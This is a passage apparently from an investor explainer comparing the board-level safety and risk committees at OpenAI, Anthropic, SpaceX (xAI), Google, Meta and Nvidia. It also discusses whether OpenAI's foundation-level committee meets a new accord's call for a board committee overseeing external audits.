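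### The six companies compared

The White House's statement of 3 December (reported in CNA, 2026) did not name a committee at any of the six companies, so the table lists each company's existing committee that seems closest to the job. Where an entry names a document, an investor should look there for the answer.

| Company | Closest committee | Members | Who appoints them | Stated powers over models | Is the charter public? | Known use of its powers |
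|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair); Paul Christiano since September 2026; Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, named in 2024 | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Can halt a release | No, but a public agreement with California sets out the main powers | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | The board, most of which the trust elects | Helps oversee safety, with no stated veto | The prospectus describes its task | None known |
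| SpaceX (xAI) | Audit committee | Glein as expected chair; see proxy statement for the rest | The board, which Musk controls through his votes | See charter | See investor website | No AI committee named yet |
| Google | Risk and compliance committee | See proxy statement | Alphabet's board; its two founders hold about half the votes | See charter | See investor website | No AI committee named yet |
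| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | See proxy statement | The board, which Zuckerberg controls through his votes | See charter | See investor website | No AI committee named yet |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | See proxy statement | The board, with no controlling shareholder | See charter | See investor website | No AI committee named yet |

KSL identifies the two members of Anthropic's committee as Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, and Narasimhan. The earlier question about what Novartis spends on Claude therefore now applies to a sitting member. Neither man has worked mainly in machine learning, so the committee's access to expert staff is especially important.

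OpenAI has the strongest stated power of the six, but it's unclear whether its committee meets the Accord's terms. The Accord calls for a committee of "the board of directors", and OpenAI's belongs to the foundation that controls the company. OpenAI could argue that a committee one level higher can be more independent. It could also give the job to the company's own Audit & Risk Committee. The external auditor might then report to directors who can't halt a release, and the foundation's committee, which can, would have to wait for someone to pass on the findings. OpenAI could avoid this by having the auditor send every report to both committees on the same day.
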